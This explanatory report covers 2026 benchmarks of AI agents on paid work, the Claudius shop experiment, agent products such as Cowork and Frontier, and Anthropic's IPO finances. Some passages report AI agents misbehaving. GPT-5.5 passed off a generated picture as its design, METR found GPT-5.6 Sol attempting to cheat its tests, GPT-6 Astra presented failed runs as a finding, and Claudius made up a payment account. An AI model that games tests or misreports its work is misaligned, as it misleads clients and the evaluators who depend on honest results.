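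Agents did much worse at redesigning an apartment. The client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted three bathroom designs, six furniture layouts, and the drawings and 3D models for them. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom that it had faked with an image generator, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. Nobody could check dimensions against the picture or build from the model. Claude Fable 5 produced a more accurate plan and a more detailed model, but a client still would not accept the work.

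In the first round, in October 2025, judges found poor quality in 46% of submissions, missing parts in 36%, corrupt or unusable files in 18% and inconsistencies in 15% (some had several faults). One agent delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes. In other submissions, a house looked different from one view to the next. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents not being able to check their own work, especially when checking meant looking at a 3D model from several sides or playing a game.

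The best automation rate has since risen from 2.5% to 15.8%. The table's rates come from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard and correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240.

| Agent or model | Results available | Projects passed | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 6 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 10 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 15 | 6.3% |
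| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 20 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 38 | 15.8% |

Some reports, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, give Fable 5's rate as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the judges had assessed only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Passing 35 of 218 gives 16.1%. If Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22 of the 240 projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The later figure is 15.8%, or 38 of 240, so it apparently passed three of those 22. No newer score seems to be public, although Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

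The rise reflects changes to the test setup as well as better models. In the first round, some agents had an hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July 2026, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a graphics processor when they needed one. A second agent also reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 3.8% even after the researchers had improved the software and time limits, so much of the later gain probably came from the models. With 240 projects, the margin of error on Fable 5's rate is about five percentage points either way. Its lead over Opus 4.8 is probably real, but the five-project gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could be luck.

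Agents also tended to succeed on the cheaper projects, at least at first. Manus completed six projects, 2.5% of the total, but together they were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value.

The index leaves out a lot of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded most writing jobs because AI could already do many of them, which lowers the automation rate. They also excluded tutoring, customer service, project management and anything else that requires dealing with clients or a team, which could raise the rate if agents do badly at such work. An automation rate of 16% therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 16% of all remote work.

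Judging the projects is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent. After the researchers adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models, the agent ranked newer models in roughly the right order, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, nearly three times the share that human judges passed. Agents are bad at opening a 3D model in the right program and looking around it, which a judge has to do to catch the fake bathroom picture.

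### GDPval, APEX-Agents and their higher scores

GDPval, a test OpenAI published in September 2025, covers 44 occupations that involve a lot of computer work, including lawyers and nurses. They come from the nine industries that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in total. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote from a spreadsheet of prices and find the relevant World Health Organization standards online.

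Other professionals in the same occupation then compare the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 48% of comparisons in 2025. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, and OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 in March and 85% for GPT-5.5 in April. OpenAI has since switched to an internal second version with longer assignments. GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 6.2 percentage points on that version, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), but the size of an improvement doesn't show how good the work is.

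APEX-Agents comes from Mercor, the supplier of training experts described earlier. Investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote its 480 tasks, and another model grades the answers against a rubric. The agent's files include duplicates, abandoned projects and documents about other clients. For instance, the agent has to ignore papers on other countries' privacy laws when deciding whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law.

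Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared the three tests for Epoch AI.

| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main kind of work | video, design, 3D models, audio | finance, consulting, law | research and writing in 44 occupations |
| Source of tasks | real freelance projects | written by experts | written by experts |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
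| Grading | people compare with a professional's work | AI applies a rubric | people compare with a professional's work |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

The kind of work explains much of the gap. Language models are best at text, which is most of what GDPval requires, while the Remote Labor Index mostly leaves out writing and requires pictures, sound and 3D models. The Remote Labor Index's projects are also longer, but length alone can't explain the gap, because agents did no worse on the projects that had taken people longer.

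Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* points to the instructions, arguing that GDPval's are more detailed than a freelancer's brief. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut GDPval's instructions to less than half their length, which gives this explanation some support. However, Mazeika and colleagues edited their briefs to include everything essential, so the difference is probably smaller than it would be with real clients.

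The scores also measure different things. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent's work is good enough for a client to accept. GDPval measures how often a professional likes the agent's work at least as much as a human expert's. If the agent and the expert were equally good and graders never called a tie, the agent would score 50%. A GDPval score of 85% doesn't mean that a client would accept 85% of the work, because a grader may prefer the agent's work even when both pieces of work are flawed.

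APEX-Agents falls in between. About 90% of its answers are text, which suits the models, but APEX-Agents also used AI to make the tasks harder. Brand and Burnham suspect that its scaffold also holds agents back by giving them 79 unfamiliar tools to manage, though they already know how to do many of the same things in ordinary code.

A score that averages many occupations is also a poor guide to any one of them. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing fields by their share of the economy, because many tasks don't justify the cost of a frontier model. Their test covers fields such as chip design, biology and finance, but omits government and real estate. This selection makes sense for tracking the best models, but not for predicting what will happen to most office workers.

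### METR's time horizon

METR measures progress by how long a task takes a person. It times skilled people on software tasks, runs each model on the same tasks several times, and fits a curve to the results:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/2, so the horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a horizon of one hour and a *b* of 0.86 would complete about 77% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

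METR's first results, in March 2025, showed that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached roughly an hour. In January 2026, using a larger set of tasks, METR put the doubling time since 2023 at a little over four months. A month later it estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range of 6 to 98 hours. The best models had begun to complete nearly all of METR's tasks, and it had too few long tasks to tell where they would start to fail.

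Cheating has also made newer models harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more attempts to cheat than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated those attempts. Evaluators can count a run in which the agent finds a forbidden shortcut as a success, count it as a failure or exclude it, and with enough such runs that choice largely determines the estimate.

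METR warns that the horizon is often misread. It measures how long the work takes a person, and an agent may finish a ten-hour task in twenty minutes or take all night. A person who has to rely on the result would also want a success rate far above 50%. The people METR timed were skilled but new to the project, and an employee who knows the code can be much faster. When METR gave outside contractors some jobs its own staff had done, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long.

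The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, and a program usually scores them. In August 2025 METR checked how much this matters by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from real open-source projects. The code passed the automated tests 38% of the time, but when METR reviewed the passing versions by hand, none was ready to use without more work. Common faults included missing documentation and too few new tests.

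Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR found in 2025 that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating software through the screen than for programming. On the Remote Labor Index, success rates were flat or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed. This casts doubt on the method for mixed work, because the formula assumes that tasks get harder for AI as they take people longer. Agents could finish in minutes some coding or digital art projects that take people a long time, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled musician may do quickly.

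Longer tasks do seem to be harder for agents when they have to keep track of things across several programs. OSWorld 2.0, a 2026 successor to the computer-use test described earlier, has 108 tasks that take a person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the original. Clark reports that the best agent, using Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the available points. Success fell sharply on longer tasks. Agents had the most trouble tracking many items, resolving conflicting information and coping with changed requirements, all of which are routine in an accounts department.

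### A simulated company and a real shop

In December 2024, Xu, Song and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, published *TheAgentCompany*, a simulated software firm with 175 tasks in areas such as programming, finance, human resources and project management. The agent has a computer with shared files, a code repository, a project planner and a chat program. Other language models play its colleagues, and for some tasks the agent has to ask them for information.

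Agents earn points for reaching checkpoints, but half of the score depends on finishing the task:

score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 if the task is complete

An agent that earns four of five points therefore scores 40%, and can't do well by leaving everything nearly done.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the first round, completed 24% of the tasks and scored 34% overall, at about $6 per task. When the researchers tested newer models in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30%. It finished 26 of the 69 programming tasks but only one of the 12 finance tasks. Many of the office tasks would be easier for most people than the programming tasks, but they involved scattered files, conversations with colleagues and web pages that agents found hard to use.

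Some of the errors were strange. One agent couldn't find the person it needed in the chat program, so it gave another user that person's name. Others got stuck on a pop-up window that they only had to close. When a colleague told one agent whom to talk to next, the agent declared the task finished without contacting that person.

A later system called MUSE raised the overall score to about 52% in 2025 with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. After each part of a task, it reviewed what had happened and saved notes on what worked for later tasks. This is some evidence against the view, from the previous section, that notes can't replace learning on the job. But a simulated firm stays the same from one task to the next, so lessons from it may remain valid for longer than they would in a real firm.

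In early 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was little more than a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, looked for suppliers, kept notes and talked to customers over Slack. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work and, without telling Claudius, acted as the wholesalers.

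Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests, including a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and refused to order dangerous goods, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, it only said that it would keep the request in mind. It bought metal cubes as a novelty and sold them for less than it had paid. Customers talked it into many discounts. When one pointed out that nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees, who all got 25% off, it announced an end to the discounts but brought them back within days. For a while, it also told people to pay into an account that it had made up.

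A test that ends after one task would not have shown how Claudius behaved on 31 March and 1 April. On the first day it invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. The next morning it said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that it had no body, it expressed alarm and tried to email Anthropic's security staff. It eventually noticed that it was April Fool's Day, told people the whole thing had been a prank, and went back to work.

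In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also had proper records of customers, stock and costs, and had to follow a checklist before quoting a price. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare. Anthropic credited much of this to the procedures. The company also added an AI chief executive, which helped much less because it approved most of the requests for leniency that it was supposed to control.

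The new version was still easy to mislead. It was ready to agree to buy onions months in advance at a fixed price until someone told it that US law bans onion futures. When a customer reported thefts, it offered to hire him as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Wall Street Journal reporters ran a similar machine in their newsroom and persuaded it to give away a PlayStation and much else, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt. The reporters were trying to trick it, which most customers don't do, but a virtual employee that handles money will meet some people who do.

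### Why a high score would not mean an automated job

Brand and Burnham accept that progress on all three tests they compared should go along with real usefulness. They argue that even a perfect score would not show that AI could do a whole job, for three related reasons:

1. **The work arrives already defined.** Someone has decided what needs doing and written it down in one message. In an office, a manager often starts with a vague request and works out the details with an employee.
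2. **The necessary information is already there.** On GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the agent gets the relevant files and little else. APEX-Agents adds clutter, but its authors built that clutter for the test.
3. **Nothing else in the company depends on the task.** The agent can ignore policies, other projects and whatever the client complained about last month.

They think a perfect score would mean people spend less time doing tasks and more time assigning and checking them, as many programmers already do.

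Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, draws a bolder conclusion from the Remote Labor Index. He expects organisations with few or no people to take over parts of the economy, because AI's useful abilities are growing faster than people can find new things to be better at. Companies can also reorganise work to suit agents. If a manager can turn most of a clerk's job into well-defined tasks, an agent doesn't need to handle the job as it exists now. The job could therefore still be at risk even though, as Brand and Burnham's argument shows, the tests can't prove it is automated. The tests also don't measure how much of the work of defining tasks and checking results still needs people.

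Epoch AI tested agents on its own work. In an earlier trial, described in its article *How close is AI to taking my job*, one of its researchers tried agents on tasks he did regularly, and they failed all of them. In a larger test in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short reports and planning experiments. Each model had roughly the context of a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt without help, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

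*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. Astra then presented the empty runs as an important finding about the models. This mistake was worse than leaving the section blank, because anyone reading only the polished report might have believed the finding.

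Epoch had to remove one task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable basic chart on its first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen to more tasks once models meet the full standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that these two newer models didn't meet that standard either. Epoch's work is unusual, and its own staff set the standard, so an employer with simpler needs might be satisfied sooner.

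### What a better test would measure

Tests that allow only one attempt can also understate how well agents would do at work, where an employee who hands in a poor draft gets comments and tries again. Upwork's *UpBench* (2025) tests this on 322 jobs that clients had posted and paid for on its site. Freelancers write criteria for each job, mark the agent's work and explain what is wrong, and the agent then revises it. With one round of feedback, Claude Sonnet 4's completion rate on data science jobs rose from 64% to 93%. In sales and marketing, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose only from 17% to 31%. Upwork chose fairly simple jobs, and because it makes its money from freelancers, it has an interest in finding that agents need them. Still, the difference between the two fields suggests that feedback helps most where an expert can say exactly what is wrong.

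Feedback costs money, so a test should also count the time people spend on checking. Suppose an employer lets an agent try each job first and pays a professional only if it fails. With *a* as the cost of an attempt, *c* the cost of checking it and *w* the professional's price, the employer saves money only if the agent's success rate *p* is high enough:

*p* > (*a* + *c*) / *w*

The average project on the Remote Labor Index cost $633. If checking an attempt costs $20, an agent that succeeds 15.8% of the time saves money only if the attempt itself costs less than about $80, roughly half of Fable 5's maximum budget. On a $200 project, the limit falls to about $12. These limits hold only if the checker notices every failure, and a client may not discover a fake 3D model until after the builders arrive.

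Consistency also matters. On a test of financial analysis by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts, IBTimes UK reports. This measure is more useful to an employer than an average, because if an agent gets a different tenth of the invoices wrong each month, someone has to check all of them. A legal test in the same report gives zero to any work with a serious factual error, such as an invented court case. This is harsh, but good formatting doesn't make up for an invented case in a court filing.

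Even these tests end when the agent hands in its work, while a job continues. A test closer to a real job would give an agent six months in one accounts department and a newly hired clerk six months in a similar one, with the same managers, suppliers and unclear requests. It would measure how many wrong payments the agent and the clerk each made, how long colleagues spent correcting them, and how many problems each noticed without being asked. It could also compare the first month with the last to see whether the agent still made mistakes someone had corrected at the start.

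## 2026: agents sold as co-workers, and a market measured in wages

In February 2026 the best agent passed about 4% of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index. That winter, Anthropic and OpenAI began selling agents as co-workers. By autumn Anthropic was inviting investors to compare its sales with the value of all the world's knowledge work, and it had promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing.

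### Claude Cowork, OpenAI Frontier and Gemini Spark

Anthropic released Claude Cowork on 12 January 2026, after programmers had started using Claude Code for almost everything besides code. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) explains that a user gives Claude access to a folder, where it can read, edit and create files. It can turn screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses, for example, and the user can line up several tasks and leave. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he had long considered Claude Code a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool. On that view, Cowork's main novelty was that people who don't program could use it.

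Claude can access only the folders and connected services its user has chosen, and it asks before taking any significant action. Anthropic warned that Claude might still delete files if it misread an instruction, or follow commands an attacker had hidden in a web page. At launch, Cowork was available only to subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (2026). Four days later, Anthropic added it to the $20 plan.

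At the end of January Anthropic published plug-ins for roles including sales, finance, marketing and legal work. Each one is a bundle of instructions, commands and connections to other software, and none required a new model. They consist mostly of plain text files that a company can edit to match its own procedures. The legal plug-in reviewed contracts and sorted non-disclosure agreements, and Anthropic told users to have a lawyer check the results.

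OpenAI's Frontier, which followed on 5 February, is much closer to a virtual employee. OpenAI (2026) invited companies to "hire AI coworkers" and modelled the product on how employers treat new staff. Each agent has its own identity and permissions, can draw on the company's customer records, support tickets and other internal data, and builds up memories from past work. Evaluations, something like performance reviews, show human managers and the agent what is working. The Decoder noted that a company can manage access rights for agents and employees in the same system.

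Companies using Frontier give most approvals in advance, when they decide what an agent may do. OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026) describes an agent that settles a customer's problem by looking up the records, checking the policy and filing the update, "escalating only when needed". OpenAI published no price. It sold Frontier through its sales team, to a limited set of customers at first, and sent its own engineers to help set up the agents.

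In 2025 Google promised an assistant that would do its users' chores. In May 2026 it announced Gemini Spark, an always-on agent, along with agents for businesses. When an agent works around the clock, its user often won't be there to approve an action, and so must either give permission beforehand or let the work wait.

To check the cleaning firm's invoice, an employee using Cowork would put it in a folder with the contract and the sign-in log, ask for a comparison and read the answer. A Frontier agent could have standing access to the accounts system, pick up the invoice when it arrived and write to the supplier under its own name. The Frontier agent saves the employee more time, but its mistakes get further before anyone sees them. Anthropic has told investors that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the company using it, and that human reviewers may be unable to keep up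 with agents (Franzen, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, 2026).

In April 2025, Jason Clinton forecast that virtual employees would arrive within a year. OpenAI was selling such a product ten months later, and its first customers included HP, Oracle and Uber. Clinton was therefore right about what companies would sell, although his own employer's Cowork doesn't fit his description, because it works with its user's access on tasks the user sets.

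There is much less evidence that these agents did an employee's job. OpenAI didn't report how many agents were working or how long they worked without help. State Farm, an insurer and early customer, said Frontier gave its employees "better tools", which is how companies usually describe software. Clinton's forecast that these agents would arrive holds up. He also expected them to have far more autonomy than ordinary agents, but nobody outside these companies can check whether they do.

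### Why software shares fell

On 3 February 2026, a few days after the plug-ins came out, shares in software and data companies fell sharply. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, lost about 16% in a day, and RELX, which owns the competing database LexisNexis, lost about 14%. A Goldman Sachs basket of American software shares fell 6%. Bloomberg put the total loss across software, financial and data companies at about $285 billion. Most reports named Anthropic's legal plug-in, a set of text files, as the trigger.

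Investors were worried about more than legal software. Many software companies charge for each employee who uses their product. Suppose an accounts department has 50 clerks and pays $1,200 a year for each to use an accounting program, or $60,000 in total. If agents allow 20 clerks to do the same work, the supplier's income from that customer falls to $24,000, even though the program is as useful as before. The customer might also drop a specialised product if a general agent can do the same job or write a replacement. Nolan had suggested in January that Cowork could threaten dozens of start-ups.

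Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the idea that AI would replace software "the most illogical thing in the world", because an agent would sooner use an existing tool than rebuild it. His argument is a good one when applied to companies that hold records or data. Anthropic's plug-in contained no library of court cases, for example, so an agent doing legal research still has to get them from elsewhere. The argument is weaker for companies whose main product is a convenient interface for people, because an agent doesn't need one. Suppliers can also switch from charging per employee to charging per invoice or per agent. The fall in share prices reflected investors' fears, and few customers had cancelled anything yet.

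### A market of $40 trillion

If agents can take over work, the companies selling them can hope to be paid from staff budgets, which are far bigger than software budgets. Anthropic made this case when it filed for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026. Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* reported Anthropic's estimate that knowledge work was worth more than $40 trillion in 2025. That is about a third of the world economy, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, had claimed a $28.5 trillion market for its own listing in June and attributed most of it to AI.

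Companies call such a figure a total addressable market, meaning the revenue available if every possible customer bought. It isn't a sales forecast. The cloud company Snowflake estimated its own by multiplying the number of potential customers by what each might spend. Uber used a much broader measure in 2019, counting $6 trillion of travel in every private car and on all public transport, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity*. Anthropic counted the value of the work, whether or not anyone currently buys software to do it.

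Anthropic's revenue is tiny compared with the $40 trillion of knowledge work. In 2025 it was $4.6 billion, or about one dollar for every $8,700 of that work. In the first half of 2026 it was $16.3 billion, or $32.6 billion annualized, which is about one dollar for every $1,200. By the end of October, annualized revenue was $81 billion, or about one dollar for every $500, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). Investors could take the last ratio to mean that Anthropic has hardly started, or that the $40 trillion has little to do with what it can earn.

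Anthropic emphasised AI's potential to make workers "meaningfully more productive", and said its near-term opportunity was to "expand this value and accelerate economic growth". When reports of a $30 trillion market estimate came out in August, however, Fortune (2026) pointed out that the figure let Anthropic present its market as the value of all the human labour its systems could in theory replace. The Next Web also observed that the estimate counted labour rather than software spending.

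The two readings imply very different markets. If AI makes knowledge workers 10% more productive, it adds $4 trillion a year. AI companies that collected a quarter of that gain would share $1 trillion, a fortieth of the $40 trillion. The full amount is relevant only if AI can do the work itself, so the critics' reading of the number is the better one, whatever Anthropic intends. In one of three economic scenarios that Anthropic's own researchers published in September, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, mostly on its own (Nolan, 2026).

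Even full replacement of workers wouldn't bring AI labs $40 trillion in revenue. A bookkeeping clerk in the United States earns about $50,000 a year. If several companies sell an agent that can do the job, competition may bring its price down to $5,000 a year. The employer or its customers would keep the other $45,000. Cowork on the $20-a-month plan costs $240 a year, about half a percent of the clerk's pay. To earn anything close to a wage, a lab has to charge for the amount of work done instead of the number of users. Franzen reported that Anthropic got 80% of its revenue from such usage-based sales in the first half of 2026.

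### Contracts that outlast the customers

Charging by use also lets customers leave whenever another lab's model is better or cheaper. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who have made no long-term commitment. But Anthropic mostly buys its computing power through multi-year contracts, and it often has to pay even for capacity it doesn't use.

Press reports put these commitments at about $450 billion, $518 billion or $800 billion. The totals differ because reporters counted different contracts on different dates. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* used a confidential September draft of the filing and counted six partners. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) used the public October version and added up all the deals with stated or estimated amounts.

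| Supplier | September draft, per CNA ($ billion) | October filing, per Tom's Hardware ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Google cloud | 111.1 | 114.5 |
| Amazon | 110 | 110 |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | 44.9 |
| xAI/SpaceX | up to 84.5 | up to 120.5 |
| Nscale | not counted | up to 44.6 |
| Lambda | not counted | 41.3 |
| Broadcom (leases of Google-designed chips) | 161.2 | 161.2 |
| AMD | 20 | 20 |
| Further Google-designed chips, 2028–2031 | not counted | 125–150 |
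| **Total** | **about 518** | **about 782–807** |

The figure of around $450 billion came from the Wall Street Journal's reading of a draft, as quoted by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. It covered only cloud agreements, including those with Nscale and Lambda but not the Broadcom leases. The same contracts, listed in the first six rows of the table, totaled $476 billion in October, mainly because the deals with SpaceX and Microsoft had grown.

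Anthropic left its own total blank in October, then gave it as $895.4 billion in an amendment on 2 November (quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Nearly all of it is for computing and infrastructure. About half, $447.5 billion, falls due by the end of 2030, and most of the rest between then and 2045. The $447.5 billion is unrelated to the Journal's earlier figure of $450 billion.

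The $895.4 billion also excludes another $150–175 billion of estimated payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). These payments are probably for the AMD hardware and the further Google-designed chips in the table, whose cost depends on what the suppliers deliver. If so, the other rows add up to $637 billion, and at least $258 billion of Anthropic's total comes from deals that it signed later or didn't describe.

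Some of these commitments are firmer than others. Anthropic cannot cancel the Google and Amazon contracts unless the supplier seriously breaches them. The SpaceX deal looks almost as large, at up to $120.5 billion, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice after the initial periods end in early 2027. At the full rate of about $3.1 billion a month, those 90 days would cost Anthropic about $9 billion. CNA reported that about 80% of the September total was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

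Anthropic owes about $69.8 billion for computing in the twelve months after September 2026, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Its revenue in late October, running at $81 billion a year, would cover that, but if revenue fell by 14%, it would no longer cover the computing, before salaries and marketing. The average bill up to the end of 2030 is higher, at about $105 billion a year, so Anthropic has to keep growing to pay for what it has already ordered. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026), so it isn't close to running out of money.

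These contracts give a lab strong reasons to race. Serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use. When a customer leaves, Anthropic saves only about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue it loses, and it still has to pay for its research and its contracts. The best protection is a better model than its competitors have, which takes more research and computing. Anthropic has also told investors that it will lose to competitors unless it uses its models to help build new ones, a plan described in a later section.

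Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter of 2026, to $11.6 billion, but by 47% in the third, to $17 billion. Mowshowitz blamed the slowdown partly on users' dislike of several Claude models and on the strength of OpenAI's Astra, though he also mentioned claims that AI use dips in summer. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second. Anthropic had needed $5 billion of extra computing at short notice, which costs far more than capacity ordered years ahead. Labs therefore risk paying high prices or turning customers away if they order too little, and paying for idle chips if they order too much.

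### The listings, and what OpenAI and Google spend

Companies can pay for computing by selling shares. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, the largest offering on record until Anthropic's in November. Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion, a small part of which went to its founders. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, put the company's value at roughly $1.5 trillion, counting all shares. That is about 18 times its annual revenue at the October rate. Investors don't pay that much for the current business alone, so the $40 trillion matters to the share price even though Anthropic doesn't expect to collect it.

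Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft, AMD and Nvidia. All four make or rent out the chips that Anthropic uses, so Anthropic will spend some of this money with them. Google, Amazon and Microsoft both resell Claude and compete with it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes these overlapping roles, and Anthropic has warned that the three companies' interests may not match its own.

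Broadcom carries even more of the risk. In a $63 billion deal announced in October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom has to cover part of the lenders' loss, up to about $43 billion, UA.News reported. Such guarantees make it cheaper to borrow for the next data centre, but if a lab overestimates demand for agents, they also spread the losses well beyond that lab.

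Public shareholders have little formal power to make Anthropic go faster or slower. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust with no financial stake generally elects most of the board. Investors can still affect what it costs Anthropic to raise money. The Standard reported that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion after it disclosed financial details at an investor event. Slower growth will make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money the next time it needs tens of billions of dollars.

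OpenAI doesn't plan to go public before 2027, a delay Altman attributed to safety concerns, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). OpenAI has also had far larger operating losses than Anthropic. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites leaked accounts for 2025 that show revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion, nearly half of which went to Microsoft. Even so, OpenAI raised its projected spending on computing to about $750 billion through 2030, Mint reported. Anthropic has commitments of $447.5 billion through 2030, but OpenAI's projection can include purchases it hasn't yet contracted for, so the difference in their actual commitments may be smaller than these figures suggest.

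Google can fund much more of its AI work from its existing business than Anthropic or OpenAI can. Its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising, and in February 2026 it forecast capital spending of $175–185 billion for the year. That apparently wasn't enough, because Google later announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gave this as a reason Anthropic's lead among business customers might not last. Google would survive a collapse in demand for agents, but Anthropic and OpenAI have no other large business to fall back on.

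### Who is paying, and for what

Anthropic depends heavily on a few buyers. Five customers accounted for a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $8.3 billion, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. That is an average of around 5% each, enough that losing one would hurt. So far the big customers have mostly bought more. In September, customers who had been with Anthropic a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then, by a measure in the filing that Rijo quotes. That growth came in a year when companies were trying agents for the first time, and it can't continue for long.

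Cheap models are a slower threat. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek charged $0.42 per million tokens of output for its V3.2 model, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic charged $25 for Claude Opus 4.5, about 60 times as much. An employer may still prefer the expensive model if it finishes more tasks or needs less checking, but has little reason to pay that much more for routine work that both models do well. Anthropic has been cutting its prices, and said that its Opus 5.5 model, released in September 2026, reduced the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. It also said it had preserved its profit margins, which suggests that much of the cut came from greater efficiency.

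Some of Anthropic's revenue may come from competitors. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) raises the question of how much comes from developers who use Claude's outputs to train their own models. Anthropic is trying to limit this practice, known as distillation, but its November filing gave no further detail about the effect on revenue. These sales count towards growth even though they don't automate anyone's work, and they help produce the cheap models that Anthropic will have to compete with.

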